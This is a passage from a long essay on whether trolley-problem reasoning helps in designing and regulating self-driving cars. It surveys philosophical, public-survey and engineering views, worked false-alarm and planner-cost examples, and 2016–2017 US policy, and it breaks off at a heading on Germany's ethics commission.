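Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, report a more mixed result from a preregistered study of five framing effects. In one story, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making loud noises, but the shark will then kill a fisherman in its path. Lay people agreed more that Carl should make the noises when the question mentioned the five being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed. Moral philosophers showed no significant difference. But the framing of the gamble described above still affected them, and across all five stories the framing effect was not significantly smaller for them than for lay people. The result for the shark story would also not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Horvath and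 Wiegmann think experiments might eventually show where philosophers have an advantage, but nobody can work that out by reflection alone.

Philosophers have a better claim to expertise in argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. Other people can check an argument without trusting the person who made it. Goodall's argument about the motorcyclist's helmet, for example, would be no stronger if a philosopher had made it instead of an engineer.

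### Two ways to solve the trolley problem

In *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars*, the philosopher Peter Königs asks what the trolley problem could teach people who work on self-driving cars. He treats the problem as a paradox because people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently, although the cases don't seem to differ in any morally important way. An optimistic solution keeps both verdicts and finds a moral difference that explains them, while a pessimistic solution discards the verdicts on the ground that they respond to morally irrelevant features.

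If an optimistic solution succeeded, designers could reject any principle for cars that conflicted with our verdicts about trolley cases, and could use the principle that explained those verdicts. Keeling suggests one candidate, Frances Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm. Roughly, killing one person may be justified if the same event that kills him also saves a larger number, but not if killing him is merely a means of saving them. Turning the trolley both saves the five and kills the one, whereas in the footbridge case the man's body saves the five. Applied to cars, the principle might let a car swerve away from a crowd and hit a bystander, but not ram a skidding motorcyclist to keep him from reaching the crowd.

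Königs doubts that any such solution will work. Philosophers have looked for one for decades but keep finding counterexamples. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people accept dropping the heavy man onto the track through a trapdoor but reject pushing him. Either way his body stops the trolley, so Kamm's principle forbids both. Königs finds it extremely hard to see how the trapdoor could make a moral difference. He concludes that our verdicts about trolley cases are probably misleading, and that verdicts about crash dilemmas are similar enough that we should distrust them too.

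On this view, ethical thinking about self-driving cars should start from more general judgements. Königs gives the examples that killing is worse than injuring, and that people in cars must not shift risk onto cyclists and pedestrians, who have chosen less dangerous ways to travel. Even if such judgements only summarise our verdicts about cases, he argues, trolley cases would be a tiny fraction of those cases. He also doubts that making crash dilemmas more realistic by adding probabilities would produce better verdicts, because people reason badly about probabilities.

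The long search for a single principle is weaker evidence for pessimism than the trapdoor case, because several features may matter at once, in which case no single principle would fit every case. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's ratings, Push averaged 5.3, Drop 4.5 and Switch 3.7, so replacing the shove with a lever that opens a trapdoor closed half the gap between Push and Switch. Double effect can't explain that half, but it could still explain the rest.

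The cases people read can also influence their general judgements. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw it second. The 2015 study didn't reproduce this result. But in that study, philosophers who had read Push and those who had read Drop gave different answers about whether harming someone face to face is worse than harming them at a distance. Königs's advice would therefore reduce the influence of peculiar cases but not remove it.

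### The people who bear the risk

Pedestrians bear some of the risk from self-driving cars even if they never ride in one, so they have a strong claim to a say in the rules, whether or not they have heard of double effect. In the discussion *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers says that, as a pedestrian, he would not accept that a car might deliberately kill him after evaluating the other possible victims. He would join other pedestrians to have such cars banned, whatever their benefits.

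*Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) adds a practical reason to listen to the public. Self-driving cars can prevent deaths only if people accept them, and their acceptance may depend on how the cars behave in an emergency.

Neither argument shows that counting answers to crash dilemmas is a good way to give people a say. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) state their objection in the title of a letter to Nature, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) points out a mistake in such uses of the Moral Machine, which is to infer from how people say they would act that a machine ought to act the same way. For instance, buyers might be willing to pay for a car that always puts its passenger first, but that wouldn't make the rule fair to anyone else.

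The same mistake affects benchmarks, the sets of test questions with agreed answers that developers use to measure software. A picture of a cat has a correct label in a benchmark for recognising animals, but scoring a car's software by how often it agrees with the average respondent shows only how well it matches that respondent. This is a large part of the problem with using moral dilemmas to validate algorithms, a practice LaCroix criticises. He allows that dilemmas have other appropriate uses in machine ethics, but warns that using them for validation could have catastrophic consequences.

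The philosopher John Harris is harsher in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), where he accuses Awad and colleagues of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about what cars can decide and about the nature of morality and law. In his reading, they would find out what the public prefers, then use the result to claim popular acceptance and to persuade owners and manufacturers that the cars are well programmed. Popular acceptance may help to sell a car, but it doesn't show that the car's rules are just. Harris's criticism applies better to someone who would program the survey's results into cars than to Awad and colleagues, given their warning to policymakers.

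The public's answers may also be prejudiced. The philosopher Simon Beard, in *The problem with the trolley problem*, complains that studies of this kind merely replicate social prejudices, such as valuing thin people above fat ones. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) also objects to results that favour the fit and wealthy over people who are old, overweight or homeless. Many respondents would probably object too, judging by the surveys with an equal option.

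Public preferences can still matter if a moral premise connects them to a conclusion. Greene, whom Bergmann and colleagues quote, agrees that no "ought" follows from scientific findings alone, but says that findings can be an important part of a moral argument. One possible premise is that nobody should impose a serious risk on people under rules they would reasonably refuse. Surveys would then be relevant as evidence of what people would refuse. To collect that evidence, researchers would have to ask about rules and the reasons for them, which a picture of two groups of victims doesn't show.

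### Is it a question of social choice?

Himmelreich argues that a successful rule for cars needs broad acceptance. People disagree about which moral principles are true, so many will reject any rule that philosophers derive from a trolley case. In his view, trolley cases are about what one person should do, but society has to choose together and needs "a kind of compromise to overcome disagreements over issues of value".

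Keeling calls this the "Wrong Question Argument". He accepts that a rule needs broad acceptance but thinks moral arguments can win it. He points out that the case for criminalising theft and murder depends partly on moral arguments, and most people accept those laws. The comparison doesn't fully support his point, because nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, while even specialists disagree about whether a victim's age matters or whether killing is worse than letting die.

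His other reply is better. In social choice theory, a problem is one of social choice if people's combined preferences determine the answer. Broad acceptance may be necessary for a good rule but not sufficient. If the public agreed on an immoral rule, there would still be a moral reason to reject it. If killing really is worse than letting die, that is a reason to design cars to reflect the distinction even where the public ignores it. Keeling grants that the problem has "a social choice element". Both men therefore give a role to moral argument and to public agreement, but they disagree about which should prevail when the two conflict.

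Preferences may also fail to determine any answer. Imagine three equally large groups of voters and three rules for emergencies:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Brake in lane | Fewest deaths | Protect passengers |
| B | Fewest deaths | Protect passengers | Brake in lane |
| C | Protect passengers | Brake in lane | Fewest deaths |

Public preferences about how a self-driving car should behave could form a circle. Two-thirds of people might prefer braking in lane to minimising deaths, two-thirds might prefer minimising deaths to protecting passengers, and two-thirds might prefer protecting passengers to braking in lane. Whichever rule a regulator picked, a majority would prefer one of the others. A survey that offered only two of the rules would show a clear winner and wouldn't reveal the circle. Real preferences may not form one, but someone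 has to check before announcing what the public wants.

### Screening public intuitions

Some researchers try to combine public and expert judgement. Bergmann and colleagues borrow the idea of reflective equilibrium from the political philosopher John Rawls. In this method, a person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles. When they conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure, and she continues until they fit together. Bergmann and colleagues think a whole society can do this, taking its intuitions from experiments and its principles from ethical theories.

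To study people's intuitions, Bergmann and colleagues put participants in a virtual car with an obstacle in each of two lanes and gave them four seconds to choose a lane. The final sample was 189 people in Germany, with an average age of 24. Participants were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves. They took the ages of potential victims into account, and would drive onto a pavement if that saved more lives. Bergmann and colleagues then compared such intuitions with official norms, including those of a German ethics commission. They regard a conflict between the two as a challenge to the norm, but don't assume that the public is right. They expect people's intuitions to change as they get used to self-driving cars, so any agreement would need revising.

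The participants considered age, for example, while the commission told programmers to ignore it. Defenders of the preference for sparing children might say that a child has more life to lose. Critics might reply that a public rule shouldn't imply that old people's lives count for less, and that the participants were forced to choose. If the preference disappeared once people had heard both sides and could choose equal treatment, there would be little reason to change the commission's rule. If it persisted, the commission would owe the public a better explanation of that rule.

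This procedure is more defensible than a vote, but it depends on how much discretion the experts running it have. They must be able to dismiss some intuitions, or there is no screening, but if they can dismiss every intuition they dislike, the public has no real influence. Königs raises the more basic objection that verdicts about crash dilemmas have lost the initial credibility that reflective equilibrium gives to verdicts about cases. He would therefore ignore or heavily discount them.

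Keeling's alternative is value-sensitive design, in which engineers, philosophers and other stakeholders work out the ethical implications of technical decisions as they make them. The public's representatives would then discuss questions such as how closely a car may pass a cyclist. They would find it easier to contribute usefully to these questions than to a choice between victims. However, a company that picks the stakeholders could choose people who are likely to agree with it.

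### What engineers know

Engineers know things about cars that nobody could learn by thinking about dilemmas. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer in the discussion with Kuipers, describes a common computer vision system that failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. It missed them through long stretches of video in which any human viewer could see them clearly. A philosopher or a survey respondent would probably have assumed such clothing makes a pedestrian safer.

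Engineers are also well placed to say when a trolley case is unrealistic. Kuipers points out that learner drivers know to slow down on a narrow street where something might appear suddenly. Koopman thinks the trolley problem has distracted people from more pressing ethical issues, such as how companies decide that a car is ready for public roads.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks goes further in a blog post, calling the trolley problem a "made up question" with no practical impact in the foreseeable future. He asks readers how often they have had to choose which group of people to drive into, and assumes that neither they nor anyone they know ever has. He isn't drawing on his knowledge of robots here, and his argument is weak evidence about large fleets. A thousand people who each drove 13,000 miles a year for 50 years would cover 650 million miles. At the illustrative rate used earlier of one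 dilemma per billion miles, or about 3,300 a year in the United States, there is about an even chance that none of them would ever face one.

Brooks, who describes himself as "at best an amateur philosopher", also makes a moral judgement in passing, on a question that expertise in robotics doesn't settle. He predicts that Americans won't tolerate even ten deaths a year from driverless cars, although human drivers kill about 35,000, and says that this "won't be rational". That reaction is plainly irrational if only the total number of deaths matters, but someone who thinks a company has a special duty not to kill people with its product might set a stricter limit for driverless cars. She would have to explain why that duty outweighs so many lives.

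Kuipers acknowledges that his own profession's training teaches engineers and managers how to maximise utility but not how to define it carefully. They often define it in dollars and leave out the value of trust, which is hard to quantify. Commercial pressure can make this worse. Koopman notes that a company may find it cheaper to settle lawsuits over a few deaths than to change a design.

An engineer who programs the car always to brake and stay in its lane is still taking an ethical position, as Bergmann and colleagues point out. It may be the best position, for the reasons of grip and uncertainty described earlier, but those reasons support it only when combined with a judgement about how much each person's risk should count.

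Kuipers's wishes show that technical knowledge leaves much undecided about how a car should act. He refuses to let a car decide to kill him after evaluating the other potential victims, but in a rare dilemma he would want it to minimise deaths and injuries. A car that did so might steer towards one pedestrian to avoid three. Perhaps he objects to software that ranks people by their worth but would accept software that only counts them. Or perhaps he thinks a car should never steer towards someone who was not in danger. An engineer could build a planner for either view but would need someone to choose between them.

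### Dividing up the question

When a self-driving car overtakes a cyclist, leaving more room protects the cyclist but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Engineers can estimate both risks at each distance and say how reliably the sensors detect bicycles. A philosopher can ask whether the cyclist's lack of protection gives her a stronger claim, and whether the proposed rule is consistent with how the car treats pedestrians. Cyclists, passengers and other drivers can say which risks they would accept and why. A public body then has to set a limit and be accountable for it, as regulators have long done for railway track and new medicines, to use Beard's examples.

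In a trolley-case version, the car must either kill the cyclist or swerve into a lorry and kill its own passenger. The two options and their outcomes are given, so engineers don't have to work them out. Respondents only have to pick a victim, which anyone can do in a few seconds without help. They don't have to give reasons or find a rule that both cyclists and passengers could accept. An engineer may then dismiss the case as unrealistic, while a philosopher offers a principle and a member of the public picks the passenger. The engineer is talking about how often the choice arises, the philosopher about what could justify it, and the member of the public about which death seems worse, though they appear to disagree about what the car should do.

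## What engineers can and cannot build from trolley verdicts

Suppose the public, philosophers and engineers all agreed that when a crash is unavoidable, a car should swerve if that saves more people. An engineer would still have to turn that verdict into software. The motion planner would need information about who is on each path and where they are about to move, and a way to score what might happen to them.

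### From a verdict to a motion planner

Self-driving cars can struggle to count people. Davnall points out that a car's sensors see a crowd from the side, so people in front can hide those behind them. A car that detects three figures in the road and two on the pavement may be unable to tell whether more people are standing behind those two. High-mounted street cameras could help, but only if cities gave every passing car access to the footage. A head count is also a poor guide to harm, because a car that brakes into a group of sturdy young adults may injure them less than one that swerves into a single frail person.

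The people may also move. In one of Davnall's examples, schoolchildren run into the road while their teacher stands at the roadside. If the car swerves, the children may jump back onto the pavement and into its path, or scatter in front of other drivers. The car also has to predict its own movement, which depends on the height of the kerb, the grip of the road surface and whether the verge hides a ditch.

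A trolley verdict is of little use for scoring a car's possible paths, because it only ranks five certain deaths as worse than one. To compare many paths, a cost function needs a figure for every kind of harm the car might cause, including broken legs and small chances of death. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (Holstein, 2018) notes that a dilemma is constructed to have no good solution, whereas an engineering problem always allows better and worse ones. The paper also identifies ethical choices outside the planner, such as a manufacturer's decision to buy a cheaper sensor that gives the car poorer information.

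De Freitas and colleagues conclude in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that trolley dilemmas should not inform engineering or policy. They argue that a car could not detect a dilemma reliably enough to justify steering at someone, or carry out its choice precisely when it had already lost the ability to avoid a crash. Anthony and De Freitas (2019) add in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* that a car is unlikely to detect personal details, let alone people's professions.

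Cars cannot tell what people do for a living, so engineers cannot program the Moral Machine's preference for executives. This is less of a problem for a rule that only counts people, because cars routinely detect pedestrians, even if they miscount some. The objection about control is strong on city streets, where a car with room to swerve can usually stop, but weaker at high speed. Anthony and De Freitas also accept that developers may teach cars to prioritize detecting and avoiding pedestrians over avoiding parked cars. That is also a moral ranking, but a planner can use it on every trip.

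### What false alarms cost

Because dilemmas are so rare, even a very good detector could be wrong nearly every time it went off. The figures here are invented. Suppose a car meets one true dilemma per 100 million miles, which is close to the highest rate that Waymo's record allows if its cars have met none. The detector catches 99% of dilemmas and raises one false alarm per million miles. Over 100 million miles, the car will swerve for 0.99 real dilemmas and 100 imaginary ones:

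share of swerves that are for real dilemmas = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

If a correct swerve saves four lives net, the rule saves 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 lives over that distance. The 100 false swerves cancel this benefit if they kill an average of about 0.04 people each. If anyone the car hit had an even chance of dying, which is roughly the risk at 42 mph, the rule would kill more people than it saved once about 8% of false swerves hit somebody.

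The result depends much more on some of these assumptions than on others:

| Assumptions | Share of swerves that are for real dilemmas | Deaths per false swerve that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1% | 0.04 |
| The detector catches only half of dilemmas | 0.5% | 0.02 |
| One dilemma per billion miles | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| A correct swerve saves 0.4 lives, because braking would have saved most of the five | 1% | 0.004 |
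| One false alarm per 100 million miles | 50% | 4 |

The rule looks good if the detector raises only one false alarm per 100 million miles, but a developer would struggle to show that a detector worked this well. To be 95% confident that it caught at least 99% of dilemmas, the developer would have to watch it catch about 300 in a row. At one dilemma per 100 million miles, that would take 30 billion miles, more than 100 times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. Simulated dilemmas would be much quicker to collect, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulated sensors and pedestrians.

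Cars already on sale have a milder version of this problem. Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* describes emergency systems that brake or steer when a human driver fails to act. These systems save lives, although they occasionally react to objects that don't exist. Regulators and buyers accept similar trade-offs with airbags, so false alarms don't rule out automatic emergency action. A false alarm matters more when it makes the car swerve towards a person than when it makes the car brake hard, which may cause a rear-end collision but usually harms nobody.

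A defender of the verdict could also do without a separate detector. Let *p* be the probability that the dilemma is real, and *h* the number of deaths an unnecessary swerve would cause on average. Swerving saves lives on average if 4*p* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, or

*p* > *h* ÷ (4 + *h*)

If *h* is 0.5, the car should swerve only when its confidence is above 11%. A planner that compares expected harm makes this comparison automatically, without having to identify the situation as a dilemma. This is a good reply, but it requires the car's probabilities to be accurate in scenes its developers have hardly ever observed. If the software reports 20% confidence when the true probability is 1%, the car will swerve when it should brake.

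### Planning with a partial view

In her Brookings paper "The Folly of Trolleys," Heather Roff argues that a self-driving car makes a different kind of decision from the bystander at the switch. She starts with the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choices that includes the possible states of the world, the available actions, and a reward or penalty for what happens. Chess software always has the full board position, but a car has incomplete information about its surroundings because its sensors have limited range, other vehicles block its view, and the scene changes while it processes the data. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, extends the model to include this uncertainty about the current state.

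In a POMDP, the car has a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. After each action and each new observation, it updates the belief:

new belief in a state ∝ (probability of the observation in that state) × (probability, given the old belief and the action, of reaching that state)

Suppose the software estimates a 2% chance that a child is standing behind a parked van. A camera then detects movement under the van, which is ten times as likely with a child there as without one. The probability rises to about 17%. The car doesn't have to choose between the child and a wall, because it can slow down and update the estimate again from new camera images.

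A policy specifies which action the car takes for each belief. The best policy maximises the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Roff gives the example of being tired while writing a paper. A nap would be pleasant now, but she would get more sleep in total if she drank some coffee, finished the paper and went to bed early. Slowing near the van also involves a small sacrifice now for a later benefit, because it delays the car by a second but may prevent an emergency. The bystander in a trolley case chooses only once, so the case leaves out the value of actions that gain time or information.

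Exact solutions to a POMDP take too much computation for most real problems, so developers simplify the model or approximate the answer. They then can't guarantee that the car will choose the best action. Roff adds that a system that learns its policy would have to practise trolley-like situations hundreds or thousands of times. She mentions researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who let a drone crash more than 11,500 times to teach it to navigate, but nobody could train a car to choose victims that way. Simulation removes this obstacle, since developers can simulate any number of crashes without hurting anyone.

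It doesn't address Roff's other point, which is that somebody has to tell the system which outcomes are good before it can learn to reach them. "Unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help," she writes. Someone who uses a trolley verdict as the answer needs an independent reason to think the verdict is right. Roff also suggests that moral theories make trolley cases unnecessary, because either killing is forbidden however many people it would save, or the right choice is whichever saves more people. Foot's account fits neither option, since it lets the number of deaths determine what the tram driver should do but not what the judge should do. People use trolley cases to choose between views like Foot's and simpler ones.

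### Rules in a system that learns

An engineer who writes a planner as explicit rules can at least find the line of code where a verdict would go. That is harder in an end-to-end system, where a neural network turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking. Tesla and the British company Wayve both build their driving software around such networks. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (Gibea and Uszkai, 2026) describes a common training method called imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce recorded human driving. Some engineers hope this will let cars fit in with human drivers.

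Recordings of ordinary traffic contain hardly any dilemmas, and the few they do contain show what a startled driver did. A developer could add simulated dilemmas with the approved response to the training data, or reward the network for choosing that response. Either method might also change how the network drives when there is no dilemma. A separate program could instead check the network's chosen path and reject any path that breaks a fixed limit. This works well for a limit such as a minimum distance from a cyclist. To check whether a path spares the greater number, the program would need its own count of the people on each path, which brings back the problems of detection.

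Explicit calculations are also easier to examine after a crash. Goodall argues that investigators could inspect the probabilities and costs that a risk-based planner used, trace why it chose its path and adjust the figures. With a neural network, they can see what the car did and rerun the scene with small changes, but they may not find a reason that anyone can put into words.

Keeling calls the objection based on this mismatch the "Impossible Deliberation Argument". The objection is that cars can't deliberate as trolley verdicts require, because the verdicts take the form of rules and learned systems don't follow explicit rules. He accepts it against algorithms that take a trolley case as input. For other uses, he replies with a distinction from debates about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. The distinction is between a criterion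 of rightness, which explains what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing an action. A utilitarian can think that only consequences matter and still advise people to be grateful and kind rather than to calculate, because people who calculate may do more harm.

For example, given the false-alarm figures, someone who believes five deaths are worse than one should reject the swerving rule if false swerves kill more than 0.04 people each on average. A car that always brakes in its lane would then save more lives over a year, even though it never counts the people at risk. She uses the trolley verdict to compare the two designs, but the car itself follows the simpler braking rule.

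Keeling's distinction therefore makes trolley verdicts compatible with learned driving, since engineers can judge a network's behaviour by a criterion that the network doesn't contain. But they still need a measurable version of it. If killing is worse than letting die, for example, testers could count how often a car steers towards someone who was not in danger, and reject a software update that does so more often. It's less clear what they would measure for Kamm's principle, which depends on whether a death is a means of saving others or part of the same event.

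### Everyday choices and small shifts in risk

Himmelreich proposes studying ordinary situations instead of dilemmas. Gibea and Uszkai quote his examples: approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility, turning left across oncoming traffic, and getting through a busy intersection. For a left turn, engineers have to set how large a gap the car waits for. A larger gap is safer for its passengers and the oncoming driver, but it delays everyone behind, and one of them may try something reckless. These situations come up many times a day for every car, so engineers can compare settings using real traffic.

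Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, use statistics to connect everyday driving to the trolley problem. Bull bars are metal frames on the front of a vehicle that protect it in a collision but make the impact more dangerous for pedestrians. Drivers who fit them don't choose to kill anybody, but across millions of vehicles the bars shift risk from the people inside to the people outside. The European Union regulated bull bars to shift some of that risk back. Small changes in a self-driving car's position in its lane can have the same kind of effect.

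In this invented example, a company's self-driving cars keep to the middle of their lanes and are involved in crashes that kill 100 cyclists and 20 of the cars' own passengers a year. If the cars leave cyclists a little more room, the figures might become 80 and 25, and if they leave still more, 75 and 32. The first change prevents four cyclists' deaths for each additional passenger who dies. The second prevents five more cyclists' deaths, but seven more passengers die, so it makes sense only if cyclists have a special claim to protection. The company has to choose a lane position, and its choice will affect who dies.

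This is probably the best case for telling engineers about trolley problems. It requires no detector or split-second decision, and it applies even if a car never meets a dilemma. Trolley cases raise the same question of how to trade harm to one group against harm to another, but their answers carry over less well, because a verdict about one certain death doesn't settle how to spread tiny risks over many people.

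### Planners that distribute risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned the question of who should bear how much risk into working software. Their planner repeats four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they keep risk below a maximum acceptable level.
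3. It scores the paths in the best available level with a cost function.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost for one time step, then starts again.

The risk to each person is the expected harm from a collision, with harm measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated harm from American crash data, using the probability of a serious injury. Harm depends mainly on how much a collision changes a vehicle's speed. For vehicle A in a collision with vehicle B, the change is

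Δ*v* = *m*_B ÷ (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a two-tonne car travelling at 30 mph hits a stationary one-tonne car, the lighter car's speed changes by 20 mph and the heavier car's by 10. The model also takes account of which part of the vehicle is hit and whether someone is unprotected, like a cyclist. It deliberately ignores age and sex.

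When at least one path is fully valid, the planner adds the costs of risk, comfort and progress. The risk cost is

*J*_risk = *w*_B*J*_B + *w*_E*J*_E + *w*_M*J*_M − *w*_B*J*_R

The weights *w* determine how much each principle counts, and the terms are:

- *J*_B, the average risk to all road users
- *J*_E, the average difference in risk between pairs of road users
- *J*_M, the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is
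- *J*_R, the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule

Subtracting *J*_R gives less weight to the safety of people who caused the danger, but never reduces that weight to zero.

If no path is fully valid, the planner ignores comfort and progress and minimises the risk cost alone. A crash dilemma is just a moment when every remaining path has a high cost. The planner handles it with the same formula it uses to decide whether to overtake a cyclist.

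Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, while other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less. When crashes occurred in the simulations, however, the harm to other road users as a whole was similar under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The simulated road users never reacted to the car, so the researchers couldn't test the responsibility term.

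The formula leaves the weights and the maximum acceptable risk for society to decide. People can see from it exactly what they would be deciding, which is a real improvement on asking them to pick a victim.

### Testing a formula with an imagined case

A trolley case can help check such a formula. Goodall treats these cases as edge cases, extreme inputs that a tester uses to find where a design fails. His case of the two motorcyclists exposes a fault in any planner that simply minimises injuries, because it would hit the one wearing a helmet. Geisslinger and colleagues' harm model has no input for helmets, so their planner would pass this test.

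It does less well on another imagined case. Suppose a car has one passenger and is near one cyclist, the worst possible harm is the same on every path, and nobody is at fault. With equal weights, the remaining terms give these costs:

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average risk | Difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
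| C | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The planner prefers B to A. The total risk is slightly higher on B, but the passenger and the cyclist share it more evenly, as Geisslinger and colleagues intended. But if B is blocked, the planner prefers C to A, although C is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist. This preference is open to what philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality, that making the better-off worse off can reduce inequality without helping anyone. In this example, the planner no longer prefers C to A if the weight on equality is less than half the weight on average risk.

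The test is useful even if no car ever meets this exact choice. The fault is in the formula, so it could affect ordinary driving whenever a path adds a little risk for the passenger without reducing anyone else's. To find it, a tester needs only a few invented numbers and the moral judgement, which few people would dispute, that nobody should bear extra risk for no benefit.

### Whose estimate of the risk?

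Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that earlier planners assess risk only from the self-driving car's point of view. A car moving through another driver's blind spot may have enough information to pull in safely, but the other driver doesn't know it is there and might move across at the wrong moment. Their planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do.

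Critics say that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner misses differences in what people know and in how badly a collision would hurt them. They seem mistaken about injuries, since the formula for Δ*v* gives the lighter vehicle the larger change in speed. Their criticism about knowledge is fair, because the planner's probabilities come only from the car's own predictions.

Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios with three versions of their planner. The egoistic version minimised risk from the car's point of view, the altruistic version minimised it from the other road users' points of view, and the collective version minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The collective version also merged into a narrow gap when others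 could easily predict its movements and waited for a larger one when they couldn't.

The altruistic version had the highest total risk because it put so much of the risk on the car itself. Many people in surveys and simulators choose to sacrifice the passenger in a dilemma, but a planner that routinely did this would increase total risk, at least in these simulations. The percentages need some caution because they describe estimated risk rather than injuries, other vehicles didn't react to the car, and the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand. T-junctions also made up 547 of the 683 scenarios.

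### Common sense and practical wisdom

A car can score well on risk and still drive in ways that other people can't make sense of. In 2021 De Freitas and another group of colleagues proposed replacing driverless dilemmas with tests of common sense. They want a car's behaviour to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. Predictable means that people can anticipate the car's manoeuvres from its past behaviour, and uniform means that it treats similar situations alike.

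A tester can apply most of these standards to any recorded drive. A car that brakes for a plastic bag on one street but not for an identical bag on the next isn't driving uniformly, whatever the outcome. "Reasonable" is harder to apply, because De Freitas and colleagues define it as not offending against logic or justice, and people disagree about what justice requires. The standards are more useful for identifying driving that nearly everyone would call bad than for settling how much risk a passenger should bear to protect a cyclist.

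Gibea and Uszkai want cars to have something like *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. In driving, they define it as the ability to make decisions that suit the context and draw on experience, especially when road users have to coordinate. For instance, drivers flash their headlights to let someone merge and their hazard lights to say thank you. A car that knows only the traffic code may misread both. They don't think copying human drivers is enough, because imitation learning lacks an ethical framework to guide the engineers who use it.

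Rules can't cover every signal between drivers, and a car that learns by imitating recordings may copy a rude or dangerous driver. Engineers can't fill this gap by optimising for wisdom unless they have a way to recognise it. Two experienced drivers may disagree about whether a flash of headlights means "go ahead" or "watch out", and a car that guesses wrong could cause a crash that a more cautious one would have avoided.

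### What companies say about dilemmas

Developers have published little about how their cars would choose between victims. *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) compared the academic literature with business and technical reports from companies with permits to test self-driving cars in California. The trolley problem dominated the academic discussion of ethics. The companies didn't discuss such dilemmas directly in their reports, although some alluded to extreme situations and accepted that self-driving cars would still have accidents. They gave priority to safety and cybersecurity, and seemed to favour designs that would limit their legal liability.

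This silence is weak evidence that engineers find dilemmas irrelevant. A company has good commercial and legal reasons not to publish a document about whom its cars would hit, even if its staff discuss the subject. But Davnall quotes Andrew Chatham, who worked on Google's cars, as saying in 2016 that the answer is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'". That is a decision procedure in Keeling's sense, though it leaves open what a car should do when braking isn't the answer.

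In *How should autonomous vehicles drive?* (2022), Bin-Nun, Derler and colleagues, most of whom worked for the self-driving company Motional, place the moral choices in ordinary driving and ask what counts as proper driving when objectives conflict. Human drivers can fall back on experience and common sense, they write, whereas a self-driving car may depend on principles its designers set in advance. Many governments point to the existing rules of the road as a description of good driving, but those rules often leave difficult decisions to judgement. American model traffic law, for example, requires a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, which a developer has to turn into a number.

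## How trolley cases entered rules for self-driving cars

Legislators wrote traffic law for human drivers and included no instructions for choosing between victims. In 2016, officials in the United States and Germany began to ask whether self-driving cars needed such instructions. The Americans raised the question in voluntary guidance and dropped it a year later. Germany, and later the European Union, wrote part of their answer into law.

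### The American guidance of 2016

In September 2016, three months after the Moral Machine went online, the US Department of Transportation published its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. The department asked developers to assess their cars under 15 headings, including ethical considerations. Under that heading, it described a "dilemma situation" in which a car can protect one person only by endangering another, and asked for solutions that would be "broadly acceptable".

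The same item gave the more ordinary example of a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. The car may have to cross a double yellow line to get past, which most states forbid. It must then balance making progress against obeying the law and avoiding oncoming traffic.

The department replaced the policy in September 2017 with guidance under 12 headings, which no longer included ethics. Both documents were voluntary, so the change removed no legal duty. But it dropped the question about dilemmas and also the one about the yellow line, which comes up in everyday driving.

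### Germany's ethics commission

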